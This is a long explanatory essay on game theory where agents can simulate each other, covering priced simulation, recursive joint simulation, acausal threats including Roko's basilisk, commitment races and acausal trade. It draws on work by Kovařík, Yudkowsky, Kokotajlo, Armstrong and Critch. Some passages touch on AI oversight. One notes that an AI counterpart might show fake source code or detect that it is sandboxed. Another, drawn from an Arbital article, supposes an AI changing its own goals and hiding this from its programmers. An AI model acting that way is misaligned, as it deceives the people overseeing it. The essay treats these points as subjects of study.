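Bobble earns $25,000 if simulation costs Alice less than $20,000, and nothing if it costs more. Bobble would therefore benefit from lowering her cost by publishing its code, writing it clearly, or paying part of her bill. Suppose simulation costs $30,000 and Bobble offers to pay $11,000 whenever Alice simulates. Her cost falls to $19,000, which is low enough for the equilibrium to exist. Bobble pays the subsidy 5/6 of the time, so Bobble still earns about $15,800 on average.

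Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, note that an agent can also raise the price by obscuring its design, and has reason to if its interests oppose the simulator's. They doubt that a subsidy could bring the price down to zero in practice, because a simulator paid for a thorough analysis will be tempted to do a less thorough one and keep the difference.

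Being simulated can help even an agent that nobody distrusts, because it makes the agent's commitment visible. The economist Felix Várdy studied this benefit in 2004, using essentially the same model. In the following example from Kovařík and colleagues, the simulator chooses the row and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

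Without simulation, the column player chooses left, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the simulator does. The simulator replies with bottom, so the simulator gets 2 and the column player gets 1. When simulation costs little, there is a second equilibrium, in which the column player nearly always chooses right and the simulator nearly always replies with top. The simulator's payoff falls to about 1 and the column player's rises to 2. Simulating is optional, but the column player can benefit from the possibility that the simulator will do it. The simulator is at the same kind of disadvantage in Slepnev's game of writing down numbers.

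### When simulation does harm

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the simulated player can never benefit. In a guessing game, for example, a simulator that can easily learn which number its opponent has picked will win more often, so the opponent will lose more often.

Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people who can start a business together and earn 100 each. One of them will keep his share in an account with a four-letter password. His partner gets 200 if she guesses the password and steals the money, but loses 999 if she guesses wrong and goes to jail. With 456,976 possible passwords, she wouldn't try. But if she can simulate him for less than 100, she can learn the password and profit by stealing. He expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

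In some games, the best price for simulation is neither very low nor very high. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, Alice decides whether to deal with Bob, who can also decline. If both agree, Bob secretly chooses between two projects.

- In the joint project, each earns 100, but if Alice has simulated Bob she can steal his share and get 200, leaving him with nothing or slightly less.
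- In a rigged guessing game, Alice almost certainly loses 150 to Bob, but if she has simulated him she wins 150 from him instead.

If Alice can never simulate, Bob chooses the guessing game, so she refuses to deal with him. If she can simulate for free, she wins whichever project he chooses, so Bob refuses. If simulating costs 101, Alice would lose 1 by doing it just to rob Bob in the joint project, but simulating still protects her from the guessing game. She then simulates about a quarter of the time, and Bob nearly always chooses the joint project. She averages almost 100 and he averages about 75. Kovařík and colleagues give the chance that Bob chooses the guessing game as 1 in 400, but their payoffs imply 1 in 200.

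With the same payoffs, an equilibrium of this kind exists at any price between 100 and 180. Bob would also do better if he lost more when Alice caught him playing the guessing game, because she could then deter him while simulating him and stealing from him less often.

All these results assume that the simulation is accurate and that the agent Alice examines is the one she will deal with. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that Bobble might show her fake source code or change the program afterwards. A company may refuse to share its code to protect trade secrets. Like the FairBot's opponents, the assistant must also be unable to detect that it is in a sandbox.

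### Counterparts that randomise

So far, the simulator has learned the other player's exact move, even if that player chose it at random. This may not be possible when the other player is a program with its own source of random numbers. For instance, a simulator that reads the code of a robot playing rock-paper-scissors might learn only that the robot plays each move a third of the time.

In a 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues study a version of the trust game in which Bob submits a robot to act for him. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn the probabilities with which it chooses its moves. Cooperation earns each player $20,000, while defection costs Alice $100,000 and gives Bob the same amount.

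If Alice could learn the robot's exact move, an equilibrium like the earlier one would exist, and she would average $17,600. When she can learn only the probabilities, that equilibrium no longer exists.

1. Bob considers submitting a robot that always cooperates. If Alice simulates it, she will trust it.
2. She would also trust a robot that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and Bob would earn more from that one.
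3. He can continue down to 83.3 per cent, where trusting the robot earns Alice nothing on average. She needs a rate of at least 85 per cent to recover her $2,000, but once she has simulated, that money is gone and no longer affects her choice.
4. Alice foresees that simulating will lose her money, so she doesn't simulate. Bob then has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates, and she walks out.

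Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation creates no equilibrium that both players prefer if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting and never chooses a move when another would be better for both. The simulated player can reply in a way that holds the simulator to the payoff it could have secured anyway, so the simulator gains nothing to offset the cost of simulating.

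The outcome changes if Alice can also trust the robot partially. Suppose she can protect most of her money, so that cooperation earns each player only $10,000, while defection costs her $25,000 and gives Bob that amount. The robot cannot tell which level of trust she has chosen. After simulating, Alice prefers full trust if the robot cooperates at least 88.2 per cent of the time, and partial trust if the rate is slightly lower. Bob earns much more from full trust, so he sets the rate at 88.2 per cent. Alice then earns about $5,900, which is enough to cover the price of the simulation.

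Bob is still tempted to defect, because Alice may decide not to simulate. With these payoffs, he submits the 88.2 per cent robot 92 per cent of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8 per cent. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. This equilibrium holds only while the price of simulating is below about $4,800, so the benefit is more fragile than when Alice could learn the exact move.

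Unpredictability can also help. In the password example, a simulator that learns only probabilities would discover that the password is random but not what it is, so the business partners could work together as before. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which learning the probabilities makes both players better off, but learning the exact moves does not. They also find that simulation can help when the players must both trust each other and coordinate on one of several deals, because it reveals which deal the other player's robot is aiming for.

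### Watching a shared simulation

In all of these models, only one player simulates. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), both players watch the same simulation of their game. A hypothetical device with both players' source code shows them the simulated game on a screen before they choose their moves.

One simulation is not enough to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who have seen a simulation know they are in the real game and that nobody will react to their moves, so they defect. The simulated agents, who have seen no simulation themselves, can predict this, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

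Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents their own device. Each time a pair of agents faces the game, the following happens.

1. With some probability, such as 1 per cent, the device refuses to run a simulation, and the agents choose their moves immediately.
2. Otherwise, it simulates the whole situation, including another use of the device.
3. The agents watch the result, along with the results of any simulations inside it, and then choose their moves.

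Only the real agents' moves count towards the payoffs. Simulated agents have the same goal as real ones: a good result in the real game. An agent knows how many simulations it has watched, but not whether it is in a simulation that others are watching.

As in a chain of grounded FairBots, the deepest simulation is like the first round of a repeated game and the real game is like the last. Let $p$ be the probability that the device runs a simulation when asked. The chance that the real game is preceded by exactly $t$ simulated rounds is $(1-p)p^t$. If $u_t$ is a player's average payoff from the moves made after watching $t$ rounds, its overall average is

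$$(1-p)\left(u_0 + p\,u_1 + p^2 u_2 + \dots\right).$$

This is also the standard formula for an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts $p$ times as much as the one before, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. Kovarik and colleagues prove that any strategies give the same average payoffs in both games. The two games therefore have the same equilibria, and the folk theorem for repeated games carries over for any number of players.

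We can check this with the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4. Suppose both agents play grim trigger, cooperating unless they have seen a defection in any simulation. However many rounds an agent has watched, the chance that it is in the real game is $1-p$. If it defects, it gets 4 in that case. Otherwise the agents watching it see the defection, everyone above them defects too, and the real payoff is 1. Defecting therefore yields

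$$4(1-p) + p = 4 - 3p,$$

which is no more than 3 as long as $p$ is at least one third. A constant defector earns the same against a grounded FairBot whose ε equals the device's refusal rate. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should assign probabilities to its own place in a scenario, but this rarely matters here. By the time an agent has to act, it knows how many rounds it has watched, and most of the rival methods give the same answer.

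This scheme uses little computation, because each level adds only one more simulated round. With $p = 1/2$, the device runs one simulated round on average, and neither agent gains by defecting. Kovarik and colleagues leave the cost of simulation to future work. But if the agents are charged for the device whatever they do, the charge doesn't change their incentives. The device then raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 3, so it is worth using if it costs each of them less than 2 on average.

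A fixed limit on simulation depth, known to both agents, would prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the device runs each simulation with probability 0.8 but never goes beyond three levels. An agent that has watched three rounds knows that it is in the real game, so it defects. An agent that has watched two can foresee this and defects too, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the deepest. Cooperation therefore requires the agents to be unsure when the simulations will stop. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a human overseer who has to pull a lever for each new level and will eventually lose patience. In some other games, cooperation can survive a fixed limit.

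As in program games, the folk theorem also allows bad outcomes. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and an agent can use grim trigger to demand unfair terms, such as the right to defect against a cooperating counterpart whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to help in practice, because every player must agree to use it and would agree only if it expected to gain.

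It is sometimes easy to keep simulated agents from being able to tell that they are in a simulation. For example, Alice and Bob might each be willing to give a lot to a charity if the other does the same. They could each send a program to a trusted third party, who would run the nested simulations and donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each. The programs would receive only the amounts from earlier rounds, so they couldn't tell which round was real. But if the programs had to donate through Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

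### When the counterpart simulates back

Neither player's strategy affects the price of simulation in the priced games, so Alice pays $7,000 whatever Bobble's assistant does. Researchers have relaxed other parts of this model. In games with espionage, which Eilon Solan and Leeat Yariv introduced in 2004, the buyer gets only an imperfect signal of the other player's move. In the oracle games that Matthew Young and Andrew Belmonte described in 2020, a larger payment gives the buyer a better chance of learning the move. But in both kinds of game, only one player can pay for information about the other's move.

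If the assistant also simulates Alice before it acts, her price is no longer fixed, because running the assistant includes running its simulation of her. Let $w$ be the cost of running either side's own reasoning, $s$ the probability that Alice simulates the assistant, and $r$ the probability that the assistant simulates Alice. If simulated copies behave like the originals and run at full speed, the average price $c_A$ of simulating the assistant and the average price $c_B$ of simulating Alice are

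$$c_A = w + r\,c_B \quad \text{and} \quad c_B = w + s\,c_A, \quad \text{so} \quad c_A = \frac{w(1+r)}{1-rs}.$$

If *w* is an illustrative $2,000 and Alice simulates 5/6 of the time, as before, her price is $2,000 when the assistant never simulates her, about $5,100 when it does so half the time, and $24,000 when it always does. The $24,000 is more than the $20,000 she could afford in the trust game, although the reasoning on each side costs no more than before. Alice could reduce the $24,000 to $8,000 by simulating only half the time, but Bobble would then gain by defecting. If both sides always simulated, the price would be infinite, as it was for programs A and B.

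If a counterpart does not want Alice to predict it, it could make itself computationally demanding to simulate just by simulating her. Bobble has no reason to do this, because it would lose the deal.

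## Does the cost of modelling make threats infeasible?

Bobble gained by making its assistant easy to predict, but the target of a threat usually does better if the threatener can't predict it. An acausal threat, made between agents that cannot communicate, works only if each models the other. If this modelling would use more resources than the threatener could gain, no sensible agent would make the threat.

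### What an acausal threat requires

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished threats from warnings in 1984. Someone who says "I will do X unless you do Y" is giving a warning if X would be worse only for the listener, and making a threat if it would be worse for both of them. Carrying out a threat therefore leaves the threatener worse off, which is why it needs a commitment. Between agents out of contact, a threat has three requirements:

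- The threatener can predict how the target would respond to its policy.
- The target models the threatener well enough to see that there is a threat and what it must do to avoid punishment.
- The threatener is committed to the punishment despite its cost, and the target can tell that it is.

*Roko's basilisk*, a reference page on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, describes two agents who live at different times. The earlier agent knows the later one's source code exactly. The later agent's policy is to do things the earlier one dislikes unless the earlier one leaves it a large sum of money. If the later agent follows causal decision theory, the threat fails. The earlier agent has already made its choice by the time the later one can punish it, so punishment would waste resources, and the earlier agent can see this in the code. If the later agent instead considers how its policy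 affects agents that predict it, it might carry out the punishment, and the earlier agent could see that too.

Punishing a target that never models the threatener would gain nothing, because that target acts the same way whether or not the policy exists.

### A worked case

Suppose, for illustration, that a threatener gains 100 when a target complies and spends 30 on punishing one that refuses. Predicting each target costs it 10. A fraction $f$ of targets model the threatener, and 60 per cent of those comply. The threatener punishes those that model it and refuse, and leaves the rest alone. Its average payoff per target is

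$$f\,(0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 30) - 10 = 48f - 10.$$

The threatener gains from the policy only if $f$ is above 10/48, or about 21 per cent. It loses 5.2 per target if one target in ten models it, and gains 14 per target if half do.

Now let $q$ be the share of modelling targets that comply. The average payoff becomes

$$f\,(130q - 30) - 10.$$

If predicting targets cost nothing, the final 10 would disappear, but the policy would still lose money whenever $q$ was below 30/130, or about 23 per cent. The table shows the share of targets that must model the threatener for the policy to break even.

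| Compliance among targets that model the threatener | Prediction costs 10 | Prediction costs 1 | Prediction is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 11% | 1% | any share |
| **60%** | 21% | 2% | any share |
| **40%** | 45% | 5% | any share |
| **25%** | never breaks even | 40% | any share |
| **20%** | never breaks even | never breaks even | never breaks even |

There are therefore two separate arguments against making threats. The first is that predicting targets takes too much computation, and the second is that too few targets give in. Only the first gets weaker as computation gets cheaper. How many targets must refuse to make threats unprofitable depends on how much the threatener loses by punishing one. If it lost 1 instead of 30, it would need only about 1 per cent of targets to comply.

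A threatener might try to save money by not punishing targets it expects to refuse. It can't spare all of them, because a target that worked this out would refuse and go unpunished. But it could spare targets that would refuse even if they were certain of punishment. Its average payoff would then be $60f - 10$, and it would break even if 17 per cent of targets modelled it. Better prediction makes this policy more profitable, but it also protects the targets that would never give in from punishment.

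### When prediction is cheap

An agent with far more computing power than its target may need very little of that power to predict the target, provided the target doesn't try to simulate the agent in return. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question a newcomer posted on LessWrong, describes such a case. An alien in another branch of the multiverse controls a superintelligent AI and has it simulate many copies of a person who has thought of this possibility. The alien's policy is to torture the copies if the person doesn't take some action. The copies have the same experiences as the original, so the person can't rule out being a copy.

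The post argues that this avoids the common objection that humans lack the computing power to model a superintelligence. Here the person only has to model the alien, which is easier. In the worked case, the computation the threatener needs for prediction falls almost to zero, and more targets may be able to model the threatener.

However, the person also needs to know what the alien wants. The alien can't give the copies a hint, because they would then no longer match the original, who receives none. The person therefore has to work out the demand from general knowledge about what aliens might want. The post replies that aliens probably share some intermediate goals, so their demands wouldn't be random. The person might infer from this that many aliens want resources, but would still be far from knowing which particular action an alien in another branch would want someone on Earth to take.

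Many imaginable threateners also make opposing demands. Suppose a target thinks there is a 3 in 1,000 chance that some agent will punish it with a loss of 100,000 for not doing X. The expected loss from refusing is 300, so the target should do X if that means losing only 50. But if there is also a 2.8 in 1,000 chance that another agent will impose the same punishment for doing X, complying reduces the expected loss from punishment by only 20. That is less than the 50 lost by doing X, so the target should refuse.

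The post's author finds this objection unsatisfactory because the target may suffer whatever it does. That is true, but a punishment that is equally likely either way gives the target no reason to comply. A better reply is that one threat may be much more likely than the other. If the opposing threat had only a 1 in 1,000 chance, complying would reduce the expected loss by 200 and would again be worthwhile. The objection is strongest when the target has little idea which demand is more likely.

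### Telling a threat from a bluff

A target can understand a type of threat without simulating anyone. With almost no computation, it can imagine that some powerful agent might punish those who don't help it. From such a coarse model, the target can learn that threats are possible, but not whether any particular threatener would carry one out.

In a 2014 comment reproduced on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this gap is a serious obstacle to threats. He wrote that a threatener would most like the target to believe the threat while it spends nothing on punishment. In the worked case, bluffing would save the threatener an average of 12 for each target that models it. If targets can't distinguish a bluff from a commitment, the threatener has no reason to commit, so a target that understands this has no reason to comply.

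Economists have found a similar problem in games where one player commits to a move and the other must pay to see it. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) shows that even a tiny price makes commitment worthless in every equilibrium where neither player randomises. In such an equilibrium, the second player can already predict the first player's move, so it won't pay to see it. The actual move then can't influence the second player, so the first player gains nothing by committing. Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that commitment loses its value in many standard games of this kind, including models of firms competing over quantities or prices.

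Suppose a threatener loses 5 units of payoff by committing to a threat, plus whatever it loses by carrying out any punishment. The target loses 50 by complying, 200 by being punished, and 10 by checking whether the threatener is really committed. If we ignore what the threatener loses by making its own predictions, then in the only equilibrium without randomisation, the threatener never commits and the target refuses without checking.

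In another equilibrium, the threat works very well. The threatener commits 80 per cent of the time, while the target checks 5 per cent of the time and otherwise complies.

1. Complying without checking costs the target 50. Checking costs it 10, plus another 50 in the 80 per cent of cases where the threat is real, so the average is also 50.
2. A committed threatener always gets compliance, so it earns 100 − 5 = 95. A bluffing one gets compliance only when the target doesn't check, so it earns 95 per cent of 100, which is also 95.

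In a third equilibrium, the threatener rarely commits and gains nothing. A small checking cost therefore doesn't rule out threats. But if checking costs more than 37.5, the equilibria with threats disappear. The target would be willing to check only if the threatener committed less than a quarter of the time, and the target would then do better to refuse without checking.

The effort the target must spend on modelling can therefore prevent threats even if the threatener predicts effortlessly. Even when checking takes little effort, the profitable equilibrium depends on the target expecting a real commitment 80 per cent of the time. Players who meet often could learn this rate, but agents who have never interacted would have to work it out by reasoning alone.

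The economists' result also depends on players being perfectly rational. Morgan and Vardy found that commitment regains its value in models of imperfect rationality, such as quantal-response equilibrium, where players sometimes make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more. If the first player might make an unexpected move, the second has a reason to check which move it made.

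### Refusing to give in

Parfit imagined two people on a desert island who can each see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb and has become a "threat-fulfiller", someone who always carries out his threats. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The other can escape by becoming a "threat-ignorer", someone who visibly ignores all threats. The man with the bomb then has nothing to gain by threatening him.

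Parfit added an unlucky ending in which the man with the bomb forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore this threat. An updateless agent would reject this distinction and follow the policy that was best to adopt in advance. On both views, refusal prevents threats only if the threatener predicts it correctly.

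If the threatener predicts only how targets of a certain type behave, it may punish an individual refuser because others like it usually give in. *Is acausal extortion possible?* also objects that humans can never be certain they will refuse, and that if every possible outcome occurs in some branch of the multiverse, some copies of a person will give in. But refusal doesn't have to be perfect. In the worked case, a person who gives in 5 per cent of the time is still a bad target, because the threatener needs targets to give in at least 23 per cent of the time. The objection has force when the threatener loses very little by punishing compared with what it could gain.

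### Commitment races

An agent that plans to refuse threats has a reason to commit to this before it learns of any, and a threatener has a reason to commit before it learns that its target will refuse. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this can lead agents to commit too soon. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. Such agents threaten others when they expect it to work and give in to threats when resisting would leave them worse off.

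His simplest example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it, they crash. For agents that predict each other, moving first means committing before thinking about what the other has committed to, regardless of who commits earlier in time. An agent that models its counterpart first may discover a commitment and have to give way to it, like the agent in Slepnev's number game that could simulate its human opponent.

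Such a race can leave both agents with nothing. Suppose two agents have 10 to divide. Each can commit early to demanding 9, or wait, model the other and play its best response. If both wait, they get 5 each. If only one commits, it gets 9 and the other accepts 1. If both commit, neither gets anything. Let $w$ be the probability that the other agent waits. Committing early earns $9w$ on average, while waiting earns $5w + (1-w)$, so committing is better whenever $w$ is above one fifth.

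If nothing distinguishes the agents, each commits early 80 per cent of the time in the equilibrium where they behave alike. Both commit in 64 per cent of cases, and each earns 1.8 on average instead of 5. This conflict requires no computation, because it results from agents committing before they model each other.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that advanced AI systems would foresee such outcomes and choose better commitments. He replies that they might commit before they had thought enough to foresee them, because waiting would let others influence them. For instance, two AIs might each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but use different standard rules for what counts as a fair bargain. When they met years later, each would see the other's demands as bullying, and they would fight.

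Another objection is that humans rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could bind itself more firmly by changing its own code, and might be harder to retaliate against or less concerned about its reputation. He said at the time that he held his claims weakly and wasn't certain the problem was a big one.

Yudkowsky replied that races occur only if agents give in to anyone who seems committed. He proposed a rule for the ultimatum game, in which two players get nothing unless they agree on how to divide a sum of money. If the sum is $10 and an even split is fair, a player whose opponent demands $6 should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The opponent then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better asking for $5.

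Under this rule, an agent in the earlier example would accept a demand for 9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time. Committing early would then earn less than $5w$, while waiting would earn $5w$ plus whatever the agent got from the unfair demands it accepted. Waiting is always better, so the race to commit early stops. But if the other agent is committed to 9 anyway, a player who follows the rule averages about 0.55 instead of the 1 it would get by giving in.

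Kokotajlo agreed that sensible agents would probably do something like this, but wasn't confident that the AI systems people build would. Another participant pointed out that the other side can reason the same way. An agent that considers 6 its fair share may refuse to compromise because it fears losing bargaining power, and then the agents punish each other for being unfair. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had described properties a solution should have, but didn't know how to derive one from first principles.

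### Deliberate ignorance

A driver in Chicken can also put on a blindfold. The other driver then gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel, because the blindfolded driver won't see it. Kokotajlo replied that this is a commitment too, since a driver who doesn't look has to act on a guess. Two blindfolded drivers will crash if each guesses that the other will swerve.

Ignorance is a better defence against an acausal threat than the difficulty of modelling. In the worked case, the threatener gains 2 per target if 25 per cent of targets model it, but loses 0.4 per target if only 20 per cent do. A fairly small increase in ignorance could therefore make threatening unprofitable and protect all the targets.

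*Modeling distant superintelligences*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, suggests building this defence into the first advanced AI systems by designing them not to think about aliens at all. An AI that models a distant superintelligence might conclude that something terrible will happen unless it changes its own goals and hides the change from its programmers. According to the article, no known task would require an AI to think about distant superintelligences unless the AI was meant to act independently in the world.

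Avoiding thinking about threateners is easier in advance than in response to a suspected threat, because an agent that already fears threateners has a coarse model of what they might do. A threatener could extend its policy to punish deliberate ignorance, although this would influence only targets that suspected such a policy. Ignoring all distant agents would also mean giving up any trade with them. Kokotajlo suggests, as a compromise, that an AI postpone thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it has a better theory of bargaining.

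### Roko's basilisk

The best-known acausal threat comes from a July 2010 post by a LessWrong user called Roko. He imagined a future superintelligent AI designed to do what humanity would want on reflection. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, he argued, so it might commit in advance to punishing people who knew about risks to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who had thought about the argument would be the most likely targets, because they could model the AI better. The thought experiment became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because reading the argument supposedly put people in danger.

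Rob Bensinger explained in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that Roko was arguing against building this kind of AI. Many later accounts presented Roko's post as an appeal for donations, but Bensinger noted that they gave no examples of anyone using it that way. He also wrote that other LessWrong users promptly rejected the argument.

The most common objection was that the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat, because once it existed, punishing people for their past choices would use up resources without helping it. Yudkowsky considered this a good objection under causal decision theory, but not a complete answer. Theories that recommend cooperating in a single Prisoner's Dilemma often do so because other agents can predict an agent's policy and act on that prediction, and the same reasoning might favour carrying out a threat.

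Yudkowsky gave more weight to how little the targets know. Two AIs with detailed knowledge of each other might be able to verify a commitment, but he thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. In the example where the target could pay to check for a bluff, this corresponds to a price far above 37.5. The AI's actual policy would then have no effect on what people did, so the AI would gain nothing by committing to punish them.

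The other defences apply as well. Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that agents should accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail, though he had no formal proof that this policy was right. He also pointed out that torture and blackmail conflict with ordinary human values, so an AI that followed those values wouldn't use them. An AI with other goals might, but there are many possible AIs of that kind, and helping to create one might make another less likely. A person would therefore have to guess which to obey.

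In a separate comment about commitment races, which the Alignment Forum connects to the basilisk, Yudkowsky argued that rational agents should strongly oppose anyone who threatens what others value most. If enough powerful agents did so, a threatener would risk retaliation as well as refusal. However, this assumes that those agents could discover the threat and act against it.

These objections make Roko's scenario very implausible, but they don't prove that every acausal threat would fail. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that he was leaving out further obstacles in case someone found a way around them, so nobody else can assess that part of his case. His argument about human ignorance also wouldn't apply to an advanced AI that could model other advanced AIs in detail.

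When Roko published his post, Yudkowsky deleted it and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. Roko had reported that one person was having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky worried that some variant of it might be harmful. The ban was meant to protect people by keeping them ignorant of the argument, but it drew attention to it instead, and outsiders took the ban as evidence that LessWrong users believed in the threat. Yudkowsky later called his reaction foolish and said he had never thought Roko was right.

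## Does the cost of modelling make trade without contact infeasible?

A trading partner, unlike the target of a threat, gains by being understood. Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) describes, and then criticises, the usual story of a trade without contact. In this story, one civilisation values animal welfare and another values beautiful paperclips. They can't communicate, but each simulates the other and learns what it wants and how it will act. The first then makes some paperclips, and the second gives some animals happy lives. This trade is possible only if each civilisation cares about what happens in places it will never see.

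### What each side has to establish

Before it makes any paperclips, the first civilisation needs to be right about four things.

1. Somewhere there is a civilisation that wants paperclips and could help animals. It takes little computation to guess that other intelligent life exists. Estimating how common this kind is may require modelling how many different civilisations develop. If the guess is wrong, the paperclips benefit nobody.
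2. The partner wants what the first civilisation plans to make. Its values depend on its history, so a general theory of intelligent life may not reveal them. A partner that expects the wrong kind of paperclip has no reason to help any animals.
3. The partner models the first civilisation. Checking this means modelling the partner's model, which adds at least one level of nesting. If the partner has never considered the first civilisation, the paperclips can't influence it.
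4. The partner helps animals only if it predicts the paperclips. To know this, the first civilisation must understand how the partner decides as well as what it wants. If the partner would help anyway, or would never help, making paperclips gains nothing.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* raised the fourth problem with a simpler case. Someone leaves an apple for a stranger, expecting the stranger to donate because he thinks the apple is probably there. But if the stranger relies only on this belief, he will donate whether or not anyone leaves an apple. Leaving it helps only if his prediction depends on whether the other person actually leaves it.

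The four conditions must all hold. Suppose a trader loses 10 units of value by giving and gains 15 by receiving. Giving is then worthwhile only if the chance that all four hold is above two thirds. If the trader is 90 per cent sure of each condition, given that the earlier ones hold, that chance is about 66 per cent, which is just too low. At 95 per cent for each, it is 81 per cent, and the trader makes a net gain of 2.2 on average.

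### Searching for a partner

These figures leave out the cost of the modelling itself. Suppose the trader models one candidate after another, where a candidate is an agent that might exist elsewhere. Let $f$ be the fraction of candidates that would reciprocate and $s$ the cost of modelling each one. If the models are accurate, the trader gives only to those that reciprocate and gains 5 from each. Its average payoff per candidate is

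$$f(15 - 10) - s = 5f - s,$$

so trade pays only if $s$ is below $5f$.

| Candidates that reciprocate | Models per deal, on average | Most that a model can cost |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 2 | 2.5 |
| **10%** | 10 | 0.5 |
| **1%** | 100 | 0.05 |
| **0.01%** | 10,000 | 0.0005 |

If 1 per cent of agents reciprocate, an agent must model 100 others on average to make one deal. That deal yields a profit of 5, so trade is worthwhile only if each model costs less than 0.05.

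Errors also do more damage when partners are rare. Suppose the trader models 10,000 candidates, of which 100 would reciprocate, and mistakes 1 per cent of the others for partners. It gains 500 from the real partners but loses 990 by giving to 99 false ones. To profit, even if modelling cost nothing, the trader would need to be wrong about fewer than 1 in 198 of the candidates that don't reciprocate. Some of these may be hard to recognise, because an agent earns 15 from a deal instead of 5 if it appears ready to give but doesn't.

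The fraction $f$ also depends on how many other agents find modelling worthwhile. Suppose one candidate in 20 is a suitable partner, but reciprocates only if it also models others. If a share $x$ of agents model others, then $f = 0.05x$. With a modelling cost of 0.1, the average payoff is $0.25x - 0.1$, which is positive only if $x$ is above 40 per cent. Each agent gains 0.15 per candidate if everyone models, but an agent that starts alone finds no partner and loses 0.1 per candidate, so it does better to stop.

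Nobody modelling anybody is therefore an equilibrium whenever modelling takes any resources. Agents in contact could agree to start modelling together, but agents without contact have to guess what the others will do. Under level-k reasoning, if a level-0 agent models nobody, agents at level 1 and above have no reason to model anyone either.

### Smaller networks and smaller gifts

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, examined other obstacles in a 2017 series of posts called *Acausal trade*. In his model, each agent exists with some probability and is confined to its own room, where it never meets the others. It may not know their goals, but it can reduce its own utility (a measure of how well it achieves its goals) to raise another agent's.

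Armstrong first considers two agents for whom helping gets harder the more they do, so that raising the other's utility by $x$ costs $x^2/2$. If both are sure to exist, each raises the other's utility by 1, pays 1/2 and gains 1/2 overall. If each thinks the other exists with probability $q$, it is worth raising the other's utility only by $q$. Each then gains on average

$$q \times q - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{q^2}{2}.$$

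When $q$ is one half, the gain is 1/8, a quarter of what it would be if both agents certainly existed. Armstrong calls this a double decrease, because the partner is less likely to exist and also gives less if it does. The cost of modelling doesn't fall as $q$ falls. A cost of 0.01 would be 2 per cent of the gain if both agents certainly existed, but twice the gain when $q = 0.1$.

Agents could avoid the double decrease if they all honoured a deal they would have accepted before knowing which of them would exist. Armstrong mostly sets such deals aside. An agent that already exists may gain nothing from one, and the agents would need to have the same prior beliefs about who might exist.

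Disagreements about fairness shrink the network further. In a post on decision algorithms in *Acausal trade*, Armstrong notes that some agents may join only if they gain from the agents that are actually in the network. Each refusal makes membership less valuable to the rest. Designers might also build agents that refuse to trade. While looking for ways to control AI, Armstrong described an agent that counts a benefit only if it depends on a particular random event having switched the agent on. Distant agents can't observe that event, so they would offer the same deal whether or not it happened, and the agent would see no benefit in accepting.

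Another post in *Acausal trade* considers agents that are unusual for their kind. Armstrong imagines that humanity gives one person complete control, and that by coincidence her way of making decisions has nothing in common with anyone else's. She can refuse to trade without changing how distant agents treat humanity, because they know only the statistics of who is likely to exist and can't know about her. Humanity can't plan to exploit this, because a plan would make such a person easier to predict. If every agent is unusual enough, there may be no trade at all.

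Armstrong expected subtle theoretical problems but concluded that most of the difficulties were practical. He thought a great deal of trade might still happen if the number of possible agents was absurdly high. But his two-agent calculation assumes functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everything that runs the same decision procedure. The calculation assumes the fourth condition, that the partner's action depends on the trader's, and whether that condition holds is largely a theoretical question.

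Having many candidates to trade with helps if one model covers many of them. A model that costs 50 and describes 10,000 similar civilisations costs 0.005 for each, well below the limit of 0.05 when 1 per cent reciprocate. But if a trader still loses money on each candidate on average, a billion candidates only multiply the loss.

### Agreeing on norms

Critch's proposal shares the effort of modelling in this way. He argues that two civilisations need not simulate each other to reach an agreement, which would be inefficient, because they can avoid the regress by using arguments about each other, as programs can with proofs based on Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma. He also considers one-to-one deals inefficient, and says a civilisation should instead work out what many others would value and provide that, so that they all have reason to reward it. If a civilisation gives up something worth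 10 to do an act that appeals to 20 others, and each has a 10 per cent chance of responding with something worth 15, the average return is 30.

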